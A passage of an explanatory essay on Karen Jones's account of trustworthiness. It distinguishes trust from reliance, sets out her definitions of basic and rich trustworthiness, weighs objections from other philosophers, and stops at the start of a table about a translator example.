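# Karen Jones on trustworthiness: competence, responsiveness to reliance, and rich trustworthiness

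## Relying on someone and trusting them

Trustworthiness is the quality in a person that makes it appropriate to trust them. Moral philosophers study it because nobody can look after everything alone, so people have to leave things they care about, such as children, savings and secrets, within reach of others who could harm them. For most of its history, though, moral philosophy paid the topic little attention. When Annette Baier searched the great moral philosophers for a general account of trust, she found only scattered remarks: Plato blames contact with seafaring traders for distrust, Aristotle blames tyrants, and Locke writes about trust in governments. Baier began to develop a general account in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), and many later writers build on her work or argue with it.

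Karen Jones has since made a similar complaint about trustworthiness in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, an undated draft of an article that *Ethics* published in 2012. She remarks that philosophers had written plenty about trust but very little about what makes a person worth trusting. On her account, a trustworthy person is competent and takes the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. There are several competing accounts, and most start by distinguishing trust from mere reliance.

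### Disappointment and betrayal

You can rely on your chair to hold you or on the weather not to turn suddenly cold, to use two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. You don't have to be certain of something to rely on it. On Richard Holton's account, which many philosophers accept, it is enough to plan on the supposition that it will happen. Jones uses the phrase "counting on" for something close to this, where you build an expectation into your plans and would be worse off if it failed.

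A commuter who relies on her alarm clock will be late and cross if it breaks, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by it. If her flatmate promised to wake her and then couldn't be bothered, it would make sense for her to feel betrayed, or at least let down. The clock is Carolyn McLeod's illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, but the contrast between disappointment and betrayal is Baier's. Baier's own example is better in one respect, because it involves a person. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier observes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down.

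We can also rely on people without trusting them. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust," and gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, long after they have stopped trusting their fellow shoppers. Comedians, advertisers and blackmailers all need other people to react in particular ways, but this doesn't mean they trust those people.

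Philosophers therefore test whether A trusts B or only relies on B by asking whether A could reasonably feel betrayed if B failed. Zac Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, complains that everyone had used this test without examining betrayal itself, which he takes to be the feeling that someone has violated an important relationship. The test also fits some cases poorly. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager who they suspect will misuse it, hoping to encourage responsibility. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and if the teenager dents the car, the parents will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed. Jones herself pointed out in 2004 that feeling betrayed is also out of place when someone fails purely by accident.

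Edward Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, thinks trust can also be betrayed without being disappointed. Suppose B does exactly what A trusted her to do, but only because somebody forced her. B has not disappointed A's trust, but Hinchman thinks she has betrayed it. If that is right, betrayal depends partly on how B came to act, and we cannot fully judge whether B is trustworthy from a record of results. Such cases make betrayal look more like a typical mark of trust than a definition of it, but a clock still cannot betray the commuter who relies on it.

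### The attitude and the property

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies (the truster), while trustworthiness is a property of the person relied on (the trusted party). Ideally the two go together, but either can exist without the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust "justified" when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and "well-grounded" when the trusted person is in fact trustworthy. Suppose a patient trusts a dentist because the surgery has certificates on the wall and two friends have recommended it warmly, but the dentist is a fraud and the certificates are forged. The patient's trust is justified, because the evidence was good even though it was misleading, but it is not well-grounded. Another patient trusts a dentist because he likes her car, and she happens to be excellent and conscientious. His trust is well-grounded, but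 he had no good reason for it.

Jones's draft explains the second patient's position by comparing trust with emotions. Fear is a fitting response to what is dangerous, shame to what is shameful, and trust to what is trustworthy. But a response can be fitting and still be unjustified. For example, being terrified of a dog that bites is fitting, but it is unjustified if the fear is based on the colour of the dog's collar.

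The draft stays neutral on trust in the untrustworthy. The forged certificates are an easy case, and the dispute is over people who trust someone whose trustworthiness they doubt, like the parents with the car. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, holds that trusting someone is simply believing them trustworthy, so only evidence of their trustworthiness can justify it. On his view, the parents' hopes for their teenager give them no grounds for trust. Victoria McGeer disagrees, arguing that hopeful trust can change how the trusted person sees herself. If it is likely to have that effect, she holds, it is reasonable even when judged by whether the person will do what she is trusted to do.

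Jones needs only the weaker claim that an account of trust and an account of trustworthiness have to match, so she does not have to settle this. If being trustworthy required integrity but trusting someone required only expecting a good outcome, trust would be a response to the person's reliability and not to their integrity. A theory of either one therefore limits a theory of the other.

### Trusting someone with something

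A patient can trust his dentist to drill his teeth without trusting her to do his tax return. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as a three-place relation between the person who trusts, the person trusted, and a third term, which they define slightly differently. Hardin uses an action (A trusts B to do X), and Baier uses something the truster values (A trusts B with C). Jones uses a domain of interaction (A trusts B in domain D), meaning an area of activity in which one party may count on another.

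The dentist example shows why trust can be better described as covering a domain than a single act. The patient trusts her to look after his teeth, so if she looks closely at a tooth, finds it sound and leaves it alone, she has done what he trusted her to do. If he had trusted her only to fill that tooth, she would have failed him. The first place in the relation, the person who trusts, matters as well. A dentist might take great care with patients who pay privately and rush those whose bills an insurer covers. Her skill and the domain are the same in both cases, but she is trustworthy to some patients and untrustworthy to others.

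Not everyone accepts that the three-place form is basic. Paul Faulkner gives the example of a baby, who trusts its mother with no task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love. They say hardly anyone thinks Antony's love for Cleopatra is fundamentally love for some particular thing about her, and ask why trust should need a third term. Katherine Hawley, by contrast, derives general trust from trust in someone to do something specific. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that to trust someone in general is to rely on them to meet whatever commitments they have.

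According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Jones's paper "Trust and Terror" (2004) objected to three-place analyses because they miss what she called "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. Her later draft, however, gives both trust and trustworthiness three places. For trustworthiness, at least, the three-place form looks easier to defend. Competence needs a third place, even if love doesn't, because nobody is competent at everything.

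### What reliability lacks

If trust is more than reliance, trustworthiness ought to be more than reliability. In *Trust*, a pair of lectures, Baier (1991) gives two examples of what reliability leaves out. In the first, from a John Updike story, a father coaxes his three-year-old son to jump into a swimming pool, fails to catch him and has to pull him out, and the mother slaps the father. The boy grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, although she is the one who reliably defends him. A short story is weak evidence, and a reader could think the boy is simply mistaken. The second example is harder to dismiss. A man has given his bank a standing order to send the same flowers every year on a friend's birthday. The flowers will arrive, but if the friend said she could trust him to remember her birthday, she would be speaking ironically, or a little sourly.

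The accounts disagree about what a person needs, beyond reliability, to be trustworthy. The dentist example can illustrate all of them. Suppose she has the skill and will treat the patient well.

- On the thinnest view, which Diego Gambetta represents, nothing more is needed: she is trustworthy if the probability of her doing the job is high enough for the patient to consider cooperating.
- Hardin adds a motive of self-interest, so that she looks after the patient's interests because she wants to keep the relationship going.
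- Baier asks for goodwill towards the patient.
- Nancy Potter asks for a virtue, a settled trait of character that leads the dentist to take proper care of what people entrust to her.
- Hawley requires that the dentist has a commitment to treat the patient and lives up to it, from whatever motive.
- Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion look for a disposition to fulfil her obligations.
- Jones wants the patient's counting on her to weigh with her as a reason.

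Holton instead looks for the difference in the truster. He thinks that to trust someone is to rely on them while treating them as a responsible person and being ready to feel betrayed. This account may well describe the patient, but it explains little about what the dentist has to be like.

Philosophers have mostly tried to choose among these answers by testing them on cases, and they have not reached agreement. In her draft, Jones attributes this to the fact that people's intuitions about cases differ and nobody has a theory of whose intuitions count. For example, people disagree about whether you trust someone or merely rely on them when you are depending on their fear of you. She proposes asking first what we want to use the concepts of trust and trustworthiness for, and then which account would serve that purpose.

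### How Jones's view developed

Jones studied in Auckland and at La Trobe, took her doctorate at Cornell, and is a professor at the University of Melbourne. According to a biography from the Aristotelian Society, she also writes about emotion and moral knowledge because she heeds Baier's warning that dwelling on trust can make a person paranoid. Her work on trust has reflected her interest in emotion from the beginning.

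Jones gave her first account of trust in "Trust as an Affective Attitude" (1996). She proposed that trust is optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to one's dealings with them in some domain. It also includes the expectation that the other person will be moved "directly and favorably" (quoted in Cogley) by the thought that someone is counting on her. This expectation helps to explain why trust can be unwelcome, since people may not mind an acquaintance being optimistic about their goodwill but sometimes mind when the acquaintance starts counting on them.

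Jones called trust an affective attitude because it colours how we see people. Othello trusts Iago and so cannot see a danger that is obvious to the audience. Cogley replies that a belief could produce the same blindness, since people who already think well of someone tend to interpret new behaviour in that light. He adds that a person can hope that someone will come through without trusting them to. The reply weakens the argument from Othello but does not challenge the clause about counting on someone, which Cogley keeps in his own revision of Jones's definition.

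The 2012 article, "Trustworthiness", shifted the focus from the attitude of trust to the property of trustworthiness. It kept competence but dropped goodwill, because a notion of goodwill broad enough to cover every trustworthy motive had become too vague to be useful. Responsiveness to being counted on, which had been a secondary element in 1996, became the main idea. Jones still kept the affective account of trust. Jones (2018), in *Trust Distrust and Affective Looping*, a talk that became a paper the next year, uses that account to explain why trust and distrust both tend to confirm themselves and spread into new domains.

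Jones's later work also examines mismatches between trust and trustworthiness. In *Distrusting the Trustworthy* (2013), she argues that distrusting a trustworthy person can do as much damage as trusting an untrustworthy one, and that the trustworthy are sometimes at fault because they could do more to signal "who may count on them for what". Her chapter *'But I Was Counting On You!'* followed in 2017. In "Wise Trust" (2024; abstract on PhilPeople), Jones distinguishes trust that reason permits from trust that is excellent. She holds that it may be wise to trust someone even when you would be justified in distrusting them.

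For Jones, a person has basic trustworthiness towards someone in a domain if she is competent there and disposed to treat that person's counting on her as a compelling reason to act as counted on. Rich trustworthiness also requires her to be willing and able to signal reliably to that person where she has basic trustworthiness towards them and where she does not. A dentist could have basic trustworthiness without rich trustworthiness. She might be skilled and attentive to anyone who depends on her, but so poor at letting people know what she can treat that some go elsewhere for treatment she could provide and others come to her with problems she can't treat.

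## Jones's account: competence and reliance taken as a reason

### The definition

Jones's published definition is of what she calls basic trustworthiness. A person, B, is trustworthy towards another person, A, in some domain of interaction if, and only if, B is competent in that domain and would take A's counting on her "to be a compelling reason for acting as counted on". Alfano and Huijts quote the definition in full and build on it in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*.

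*From Trust to Trustworthiness* words the definition slightly differently. There, B takes A's counting on her as a compelling reason "for action", but Jones doesn't specify which action. The published wording requires B to take A's reliance as a reason to do what A is relying on her to do. A swindler may find it very compelling that a widow is counting on him to invest her savings, but if this moves him to steal them, he fails the published test.

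The definition requires competence because willingness is not enough. A friend who would do anything for you but can't drive is not trustworthy when you need a lift to the hospital.

Counting on someone is more than expecting something of them. You may expect your neighbour to be at home on Saturday without caring either way. Once you have told a courier to leave a parcel with him, you are counting on it, because your plan will go wrong if he is out. Jones points out that people often create such a dependency without noticing, and would have planned differently if they had seen their assumption. Sometimes they have to count on something they seriously doubt will happen.

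In the draft, Jones says that someone takes a consideration as a reason when she gives it a justifying role in working out what to do. Her examples include "it would be fun" and "I promised". A consideration can count for or against an action, or it can weaken or cancel another consideration. Its role can also vary with the setting. The thought "she's my daughter" normally carries great weight with a parent, but a parent whose job is to distribute famine relief should keep it out of those decisions.

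This is a psychological claim about how a person deliberates, and she may be deliberating badly. People take poor considerations as reasons, and can do so even after deciding that they are not reasons at all. T. M. Scanlon, whose work Jones draws on here, admits to doing this "more frequently than I would like".

A person can also know that someone is depending on them and be unmoved. Alfano and Huijts observe that someone could be fully aware of another person's needs and fears without treating them as a reason to do anything. Jones therefore looks for a background state, such as friendship or conscientiousness, that explains why one person takes someone's reliance as a reason when another would not. She calls this a reason-enabling condition. Different conditions can enable the same reason in different people, and her definition does not require any particular one.

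A compelling reason is one that other considerations can outweigh, but not easily. A trustworthy person either does what someone counts on her to do or has an excuse. Jones allows two sorts of excuse. Something may have stopped her from succeeding despite her competence, as when a power cut halts a dentist's drill. Or unusual circumstances may have given her a stronger reason to do something else, as when another patient collapses in the waiting room.

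There is no exact point at which a reason becomes compelling, and Jones accepts that people will disagree about whether someone has given enough weight to another's reliance. We may unfairly judge a person untrustworthy, and an untrustworthy person can claim that something more pressing came up. Jones thinks we should expect this, since it is often controversial whether someone is trustworthy. That seems right, but it means that a single failure rarely shows whether a person is trustworthy. A dentist who cancels once because of an emergency has an excuse, but if she cancels for an emergency every Friday afternoon, she probably gives little weight to her patients' reliance.

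Much trustworthy behaviour is routine, and people need not go about thinking "A is counting on me". They have to remind themselves of the reason for it only when they are tempted to skip it. Even then they may think of it as not wanting to let someone down, or just as what they always do. Baier had said that relying on someone's "dependable habits" was not trust, but Jones replies that there are habits of trustworthiness too.

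### Being trustworthy when nobody is relying on you

The definition is about what B would do if A counted on her, so B can be trustworthy to A even if A never counts on her. A retired nurse may be trustworthy to her neighbours in medical emergencies even if none of them falls ill in the thirty years she lives on their street.

Jones makes a related point with Baier's story about Kant, whose neighbours set their clocks by his daily walks. In a note to the draft, she says she thinks Kant probably was trustworthy about the time, because he was obliging and would have cared that people were counting on him. But his walks did not show this, since he did not know that anyone was setting a clock by them and would have gone out at the same hour if nobody had been.

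Now suppose Kant finds out that his neighbours count on his walks. The walks may look the same, but they can now express his trustworthiness, because the thought of the neighbours may be part of why he goes out on a wet afternoon. If the neighbours all know that he knows, they will start to count on him to respond to their counting on him. Jones thinks this sort of layered dependence is one of the things that give conventions their authority, though she leaves the defence of that idea for another occasion.

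The middle stage of the story is important for her account. The neighbours are still only relying on Kant's habits, and they do not expect him to take any notice of them. If he nevertheless keeps to his hours for their sake, he is being trustworthy to people who do not, or do not yet, trust him. (Whether people can trust someone who knows nothing about it is a separate dispute, and one on which Hawley's account is more permissive.)

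A person has to notice that someone is counting on her before she can respond to it, and Jones describes two ways of getting this wrong. Some people, whom Jones calls officious and meddlesome, think others are counting on them when no one is, and turn up with advice and casseroles. Other people hardly ever notice. Jones imagines one of them dropping the ball and apologising because he hadn't realised he was supposed to catch it. An occasional mistake in either direction doesn't undermine a person's claim to be trustworthy, but a strong tendency does.

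The definition excludes someone who never notices that A is counting on him more clearly than it excludes the meddler. He fails the test because he would not take A's reliance as a reason to act. The meddler may well pass, because she responds well when A really is counting on her. Jones excludes her by requiring that the disposition be "keyed to A's counting on her", which means that it should operate only when A counts on her. This is sensible, since someone who would have acted anyway is not responding to A's reliance. But Jones adds the requirement when she explains the definition, and a reader could easily miss it in the definition itself.

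People can also be mistaken about what others are counting on them for. It is usually help with a loosely defined project or care for something the other person values, and seldom one specific act. Working this out takes social knowledge, which is why Jones thinks it can be hard to be trustworthy to someone from a very different culture. A guest in a foreign country may be willing to do whatever the hosts are counting on but have no idea what that is.

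### What the concept is for

Jones defends this definition mainly by asking what purpose the concepts of trust and trustworthiness should serve, and secondarily by testing it on cases.

One of Jones's two guiding principles is that accounts of trust and trustworthiness have to match, so she can start with whichever is easier. Most philosophers had started with trust, and she suspects that this is partly why they could not agree about it. The principle also means that an account of trust can fail because the matching account of trustworthiness does. In Jones's view, treating trust as an estimate of probability produces a usable concept of trust, but the matching concept of trustworthiness groups together everyone who is likely to do what they are relied on to do and explains nothing about them.

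Her other principle is that a concept has to be useful, for example by helping to explain things. Social scientists hold that trust explains some cooperation and lowers the cost of doing business, which would be hard to believe if the word "trust" covered a random assortment of attitudes. A concept can also be useful by guiding what people do, as "ought" and "justified" do.

Some philosophers have doubted that trustworthiness guides conduct in this way, because it isn't always a good thing. Criminals, for example, need trustworthy accomplices. Jones replies that a concept can guide conduct without being a moral one, as "masculine" and "feminine" do. People who accept the norms that go with these concepts adjust their behaviour to fit, which makes some generalisations about men and women come true. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls such categories human kinds, and describes how they help to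 create the regularities that they are then used to explain. Jones thinks that "trustworthy" is a human kind too. Adults point out to a child that other people are counting on her, hoping she will come to care about it, and she grows up to be more trustworthy partly because the adults had the concept of trustworthiness.

Why should people want a special concept of trustworthiness when "reliable" already applies to practically everything? Jones's answer begins with three facts about human beings. We are finite, so there is much we can't do alone. We are social, so other people can both endanger us and help us overcome our limits. And we are reflective, so we can think about what others are thinking. She shows why reflection matters by comparing several things people might depend on.

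A river can flood a town. People can partly control the river with canals and embankments, but it cannot control itself or anticipate what they will do.

A dog that sees another dog preparing to attack, submit or play adjusts its own behaviour to what it expects the other dog to do.

Share traders go further, because they think about other people's thoughts, including thoughts about people like them. A trader who believes that everyone else expects everyone else to sell must decide whether to follow them or ride out the slump. The traders know that their profits depend on one another's choices. But each is pursuing her own interests, and none is depending on the others to take her dependence into account, even if she is about to lose her house.

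We can also count on others to respond to the fact that we are counting on them. When you ask a friend to collect your daughter from school, you expect him to see that you are depending on him and to act accordingly, rather than just predicting where he will be at half past three and planning around it. He can see this expectation and may respond to it even if he would have ignored a dependence you had not asked him to notice. Jones describes this as recruiting another person's agency to extend our own.

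Jones thinks the concept of reliability doesn't capture this. A river, a dog and sometimes a market can be reliable, but none of them can do what the friend does when he leaves work early because you are counting on him. Because we are limited and constantly depend on one another, we have a strong interest in people who will respond like this, and we need a word for the response so that we can encourage it. Jones concludes that "trustworthy" is best understood as that word.

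### From an interest to a definition

The comparison with rivers and traders shows that people respond to one another in a distinctive way, and we understandably want more of this. But getting from wanting such people to knowing what trustworthiness is takes several more steps of argument.

In another note to the draft, Jones says her argument establishes only that we have a strong interest in there being people who take being counted on as a reason to act, not that it really is one. She is officially neutral on that question, but her own opinion is that it is sometimes a reason and sometimes not, depending on who is counting on whom, and for what. She allows that someone else could say it is always a reason but that other reasons sometimes outweigh it.

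The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a stronger view to Jones. It classes her published account as a "trust-responsive" theory, on which someone's counting on you to do something is itself a reason to do it, and being trustworthy means responding properly to that reason. If your reliance gave your friend a real reason to collect your daughter, you can reasonably complain when he doesn't bother. But if he is merely someone who usually treats your reliance as a reason, and it may not have been one, you have been unlucky in your choice of friend, but it is less clear what he has done wrong. The neutral version, which leaves open whether reliance is a real reason, therefore describes the people we would like to have around, but something else has to explain why we are entitled to feel betrayed.

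Jones takes a larger step when she moves from our wanting people of this kind to the conclusion that they are the people we should call trustworthy. We want many sorts of people, including good cooks, without calling them trustworthy for it. Jones needs the further premise that the purpose of the concept of trustworthiness is to pick out responsiveness to reliance, and she supports it largely by arguing that "reliable" can't pick it out.

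Thomas Simpson (2023), in *Trust: A Philosophical Study*, gives some grounds for doubting this. He thinks trust matters to us partly because it lets us get more done than we could alone, which is close to where Jones starts. But he holds that, as far as this benefit goes, we are looking in the first instance for a thin kind of trustworthiness. We want people who will do what we trust them to do, whatever their reasons. If he is right, the interest that Jones appeals to supports a much less demanding definition than hers.

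Simpson also offers what may be the best reply. Threats and tricks can make people reliable, but only until they escape the threat or see through the trick. Someone who sees another person's trust as a reason to come through will still have that reason in a much wider range of circumstances. Since you can rarely foresee everything that might happen before half past three, you have reason to care why your friend is reliable, even if all you want is for your daughter to get home. This reply helps Jones against the thinnest accounts, but it helps less against accounts that require some other steady disposition, such as always living up to one's commitments, because that disposition might survive changes of circumstance equally well.

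Clark (2024), in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, objects to Jones's starting point. In Clark's view, Jones correctly describes people as limited and dependent on each other but leaves out much of what makes them social. People also need company, because loneliness harms their mental and physical health, and only other people's acceptance and love can meet this need. In one of Clark's examples, a married man goes out for a meal with a former partner. His wife stands to lose his love rather than his help with a plan.

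Jones says in the draft that she doesn't take trust and trustworthiness to be the whole of human sociality, or even the main part of it. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't quite meet the objection, because the wife's question is naturally about whether she can trust her husband. Jones could say that the wife is counting on him to be faithful and that he should take this as a compelling reason. Perhaps he should, but if he stayed affectionate only because she was counting on it, she would be getting less than she had hoped for.

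Clark also complains that Jones does not describe "counting on" precisely enough. Suppose you bet that a friend will be late for dinner. You have built an expectation about her into your plans and will be worse off if it is false, so it looks as though you are counting on her to be late. She is capable of being late, and she cares about you. But it would be very odd if being trustworthy to you meant treating your bet as a compelling reason to be late.

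One might answer that a trustworthy person has to respond only to people who count on a response, whereas you are betting on your friend's habits and do not expect her to respond to you. This would handle the bet, but it would also exclude Kant when he has discovered what his neighbours are doing and they do not yet know that he knows. His neighbours are still relying only on his habits then, but Jones wants to say that he can already show his trustworthiness.

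It seems better for Jones to appeal to the domain. Friends count on each other for many things, but not usually for help with winning bets about their own bad habits. Your friend can be trustworthy to you as a friend but not as a gambling accomplice. The drawback of this reply is that it relies heavily on where one domain stops and another starts, which the definition does not specify.

The appeal to domains also somewhat weakens Clark's objection that the account demands too much. People can rely on us in eccentric and incompatible ways, and nobody could respond to all of them. But Jones defines what it is to be trustworthy to one person in one domain, and does not claim that everyone ought to be trustworthy to everybody in everything. If a stranger plans her morning around when you open your curtains, you can sleep late, and this only means that you aren't trustworthy to her about curtains.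 Clark would prefer to say that you have no obligation to the stranger because you never offered to be reliable for her. That is closer to how most people would put it, since "not trustworthy" sounds like a criticism even when it is harmless.

Jones has turned away from arguing by example, so it is unclear how much examples like the bet should count against her. Clark thinks her method resembles conceptual engineering, in which philosophers repair or replace a defective concept instead of describing the one people already have. As Simpson explains, counterexamples do not refute such a proposal. It succeeds if the new concept fixes the old one's faults without introducing worse ones, and ultimately if people adopt it.

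Jones can't rely entirely on this defence. She thinks ordinary use of these words is "quite messy", a phrase Clark quotes from the published article, and she accepts in the draft that an argument like hers could lead us to replace our existing concepts. But she doesn't believe that hers does. She expects her account to explain what is right about most of its serious rivals, and she says there is a good reason why our concepts are roughly as they are. If an account is meant to fit our existing concepts even roughly, the cases it gets wrong count against it.

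Simpson and Clark are less troubled by the messiness. Simpson thinks that trust comes in several forms and doesn't regard this as a defect. A small child looking forward to breakfast trusts her father, and oligarchs who agree to fix prices trust one another, but he sees no single attitude that they share. Clark adds that non-philosophers generally trust quite well, which would be surprising if their concept were badly confused. A pluralist of this sort could accept nearly everything in Jones's argument, which gives good grounds for recognising responsiveness to reliance as one important kind of trustworthiness but weaker grounds for thinking that it is the only kind.

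### Making people more trustworthy

If the purpose of the concept is to encourage something, an account of it ought to suggest how. Jones proposes two ways.

We can create conditions that lead people, in more of their dealings, to take others' reliance on them as a reason. Jones's example is designing institutions so that their staff become more conscientious. A conscientious doctor or teacher will respond to patients or pupils she has only just met, because that is part of being conscientious in her job.

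We can also remove considerations that compete with the reason. Jones thinks that ordinary people are already trustworthy in many domains and "almost trustworthy" in a great many more. Sympathy makes most of us susceptible to the fact that someone is depending on us, but we don't give that fact enough weight when it conflicts with other things we care about. So anything that reduces conflicts of interest will make people more trustworthy, and a small reduction may be enough for those who are almost trustworthy already.

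Suppose a clinic pays its dentists by the filling. A dentist who wants to treat her patients well now has a reason to drill sound teeth, and she will sometimes do it. If the clinic pays her a salary instead, that reason disappears, and the weight she already gave to her patients' reliance may be enough to make her trustworthy. The change would do much less for a colleague who doesn't care about his patients. He would stop drilling sound teeth, but he would have no more reason than before to look carefully for bad ones. Removing conflicts of interest therefore produces trustworthiness only where people are already somewhat responsive to others' reliance, and Jones assumes, as an empirical matter, that most people are.

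Her guarded optimism about modern life rests on the same bet. A familiar argument for pessimism compares small communities with large cities. In a small community, people deal mostly with those they or their acquaintances know, and anyone who lets others down can expect shunning and shame. Relationships last long enough for people's interests to become entangled, and neighbours tend to agree about what matters. In a large city, people move about, their reputations follow them less closely, and they disagree about values. If being trustworthy takes goodwill, shared values or a stake in a lasting relationship, trustworthy people will be scarce in cities. The pessimist recommends cleverly designed institutions that let us get by with as little trust as possible.

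Jones replies that trustworthiness takes none of these things. Responding to someone's reliance shows a minimal sort of goodwill towards them, but it doesn't require friendship or prior liking. You can't expect people to be trustworthy in the service of aims they actively oppose, which is one reason the optimism is guarded. But when they don't oppose each other's aims, two people with very different values can each recognise that the other is depending on them, and Jones thinks that is sometimes enough by itself. For example, a passenger who asks a stranger on a train to watch a suitcase usually gets it back, even though neither has asked about the other's religion.

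Jones's definition leaves out goodwill and lasting relationships, but people may still need them in practice to be trustworthy. If these usually lead people to respond to one another's reliance, a society with less of them will probably have fewer trustworthy people, however we define the word. Alfano and Huijts, who accept Jones's definition, name goodwill, concern for reputation and solidarity as sources of the motivation to respond to reliance. They note that means of building trust in pairs and small communities are often unavailable when people have to trust a large institution.

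They also point out that a person can respond to someone's dependence only if she learns about it, and that this information is more likely to be distorted the more people it passes through. This is a serious limit in a modern economy because, as Simpson remarks, we depend for food, water and clothing on people all over the world who will never meet or hear about us, nor we about them. The stranger on the train can see the passenger and the suitcase, but an engineer at a waterworks doesn't know which particular people are counting on her to keep their water clean. She can know that somebody is, and a conscientious engineer will care about that, but whether she cares probably depends more on her training and her employer than on anything she could notice about the people who drink the water.

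## Rich trustworthiness: showing others where they can count on you

The retired nurse is trustworthy to her neighbours in medical emergencies, but this does them little good if nobody on the street knows she was a nurse. When a man two doors down collapses, his wife runs to whoever is out in the garden, or tries to cope alone. The nurse is competent and would come at once, so she has basic trustworthiness towards the couple, but the wife has no way of knowing this.

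Alfano and Huijts describe two problems with this. People who need help have to guess whom to trust or manage without it. And people rarely rely on the trustworthy person, so she misses the credit, esteem and resources that come with their trust. Jones puts it more bluntly in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*: "Unsignalled or unreliably signalled trustworthiness is no use to us." That is a slight exaggeration, since the wife might guess right, but it explains why Jones thinks we want more from people than basic trustworthiness.

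### The definition

Jones calls the further quality rich trustworthiness. Her definition, on page 74 of the *Ethics* article, has two conditions, which Alfano and Huijts quote in full. B must be "willing and able reliably to signal to A" the domains in which B has basic trustworthiness towards A, and there must be "at least some domains" in which B will respond to A's dependency.

The second condition excludes people who are honest about being completely unreliable. If a flatmate correctly tells everyone never to count on him for anything, his signals are accurate, but he isn't trustworthy in any sense.

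The first condition requires willingness as well as ability, and some people would rather not signal what they can do. In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz gives the example of someone who enjoys bringing snacks to faculty meetings but doesn't want colleagues to count on it. If colleagues did count on it, this person might well feel bound to keep bringing them. The person would then have basic trustworthiness but choose not to signal it. It is hard to see anything wrong with that, so a gap in someone's rich trustworthiness is not always a failing.

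Read strictly, the condition would also require B to signal every domain in which A could count on her, and nobody does that. For example, a dentist who would happily feed a patient's cat doesn't usually tell the patient so. It seems more sensible to apply the condition only to domains where A might need to count on B, or might do so by mistake.

### The abilities it takes

Basic trustworthiness requires competence in a domain and enough social sense to notice what people are counting on you for. In the draft, Jones adds that rich trustworthiness requires being good at judging your own competence and signalling it.

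People both overestimate and underestimate their own competence. D'Cruz imagines a nephew who has just qualified as a lawyer and begs to represent you in a difficult court case. He may be sincere and devoted to you, but he ought to have a better idea of what he can't yet do. Jones is equally concerned about people who understate their abilities. She thinks we have to keep monitoring our own abilities and need help doing it. Friends can show us strengths and weaknesses we have missed, and certifying boards can do something similar for whole professions.

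Signalling takes a different sort of knowledge, because B has to know what A will treat as a signal. Saint-Croix (2025), in *Epistemic Virtue Signaling and the Double Bind of Testimonial Injustice*, studies the narrower case of people who try to influence how knowledgeable others think they are. Such signalling is often useful. A customer in a hardware shop who uses the right woodworking jargon lets the assistant skip explaining the grades of sandpaper. But two audiences can interpret the same signal differently, so the person signalling has to know which audience is listening. Jill Biden has a doctorate in education, and among academics the title "Dr." accurately indicates that. When listeners complained in 2018 that National Public Radio did not give the psychologist Christine Blasey Ford her title, an editor there replied that most listeners would take a "Dr." to be someone who practises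 medicine.

Jones says that we are also always signalling what others can count on us for, whether we like it or not, because shared social understandings work as "standing channels". A person's job, age, clothes and accent all lead others to expect things of them. Someone who signals well knows what people are already inferring about her, and when to correct it. If relatives at a family wedding show a first-year medical student their rashes, she needs to tell them that she has so far studied mostly biochemistry. Her grandfather, who was a pharmacist for forty years, may have to speak up before anyone thinks of asking him about their tablets.

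It is easy to neglect correcting people who overestimate us, because being overestimated is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have written much less about how flattering stereotypes attract trust than about how hostile ones discourage it. Suppose neighbours have begun to ask a tall man in a good suit about their pensions. Even if he has never claimed to understand pensions, he is signalling a competence he may not have, and on Jones's account it is partly up to him to correct them.

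According to the draft, the richly trustworthy treat unwanted trust in the same way. They tell the other person that it is misplaced and invite her to withdraw it, rather than just ignoring it. (Jones makes this point while asking whether rich trustworthiness is a virtue.) If you are richly trustworthy to a stranger and find out that she is planning her morning around your curtains, you will tell her to rely on a clock instead.

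### Saying "trust me"

Jones thinks we can't signal trustworthiness by announcing it. She borrows the reason from Baier, who calls "Trust me!" an invitation that most of us "cannot accept at will". The words can at most reassure us if we already trust the speaker, and if we don't, we naturally ask why we should. A swindler can say them as easily as an honest person, so they don't help us tell the two apart.

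Jones wants people to show their trustworthiness by "walking the walk", which means doing something that anticipates how others would want to count on them if they knew they could. Suppose that, without being asked, a new neighbour sets your bin upright after it has blown over, and the next week takes in a parcel that the courier has left in the rain. When you need someone to water your tomatoes in August, you have some idea whom to ask, because you have seen her notice a need and deal with it competently, which she couldn't have shown you just by saying "trust me".

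Actions can also mislead. The neighbour might be trying to make a good impression before asking for a loan, or she might just like tidy streets. Some kinds of trustworthiness are also difficult to demonstrate in advance. The retired nurse can't show her neighbours how she would respond to a heart attack before someone has one, so they may not know to call her.

Specific claims signal trustworthiness better than "trust me". A neighbour can check the claim "I was a ward sister for twenty years", and being caught lying about it would be embarrassing. People also usually use words to mark the limits of what they can do. A plumber who says "I don't touch gas boilers" tells you what not to rely on him for, and you will probably believe him because he is turning down work. Such statements aren't always reliable, though, because people also claim incompetence to get out of chores.

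Alfano and Huijts suggest two further ways to signal. First, people can be open about how they reached a decision as well as what they decided, which lets others see what they count as a reason and how much weight they give it. Second, they can have someone vouch for them. If you trust Ben, and Ben makes himself answerable for Dan, Alfano and Huijts think you have some reason to trust Dan, though other considerations can outweigh it. Their first argument for this is that people who are competent in a field are usually better than average at judging competence in it. Their second is that someone who cares about your dependence on him is unlikely to send you to a person he expects to fail you. The second argument depends on Ben being a good judge of character, which many good friends are not.

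### A translator and her client

A person's signals may not match her basic trustworthiness. In an invented example, Ines translates from Portuguese for Paul, who imports olive oil. Her signals match only some of what he can count on her for.

| Domain | Can Paul count on her? | What Ines signals | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
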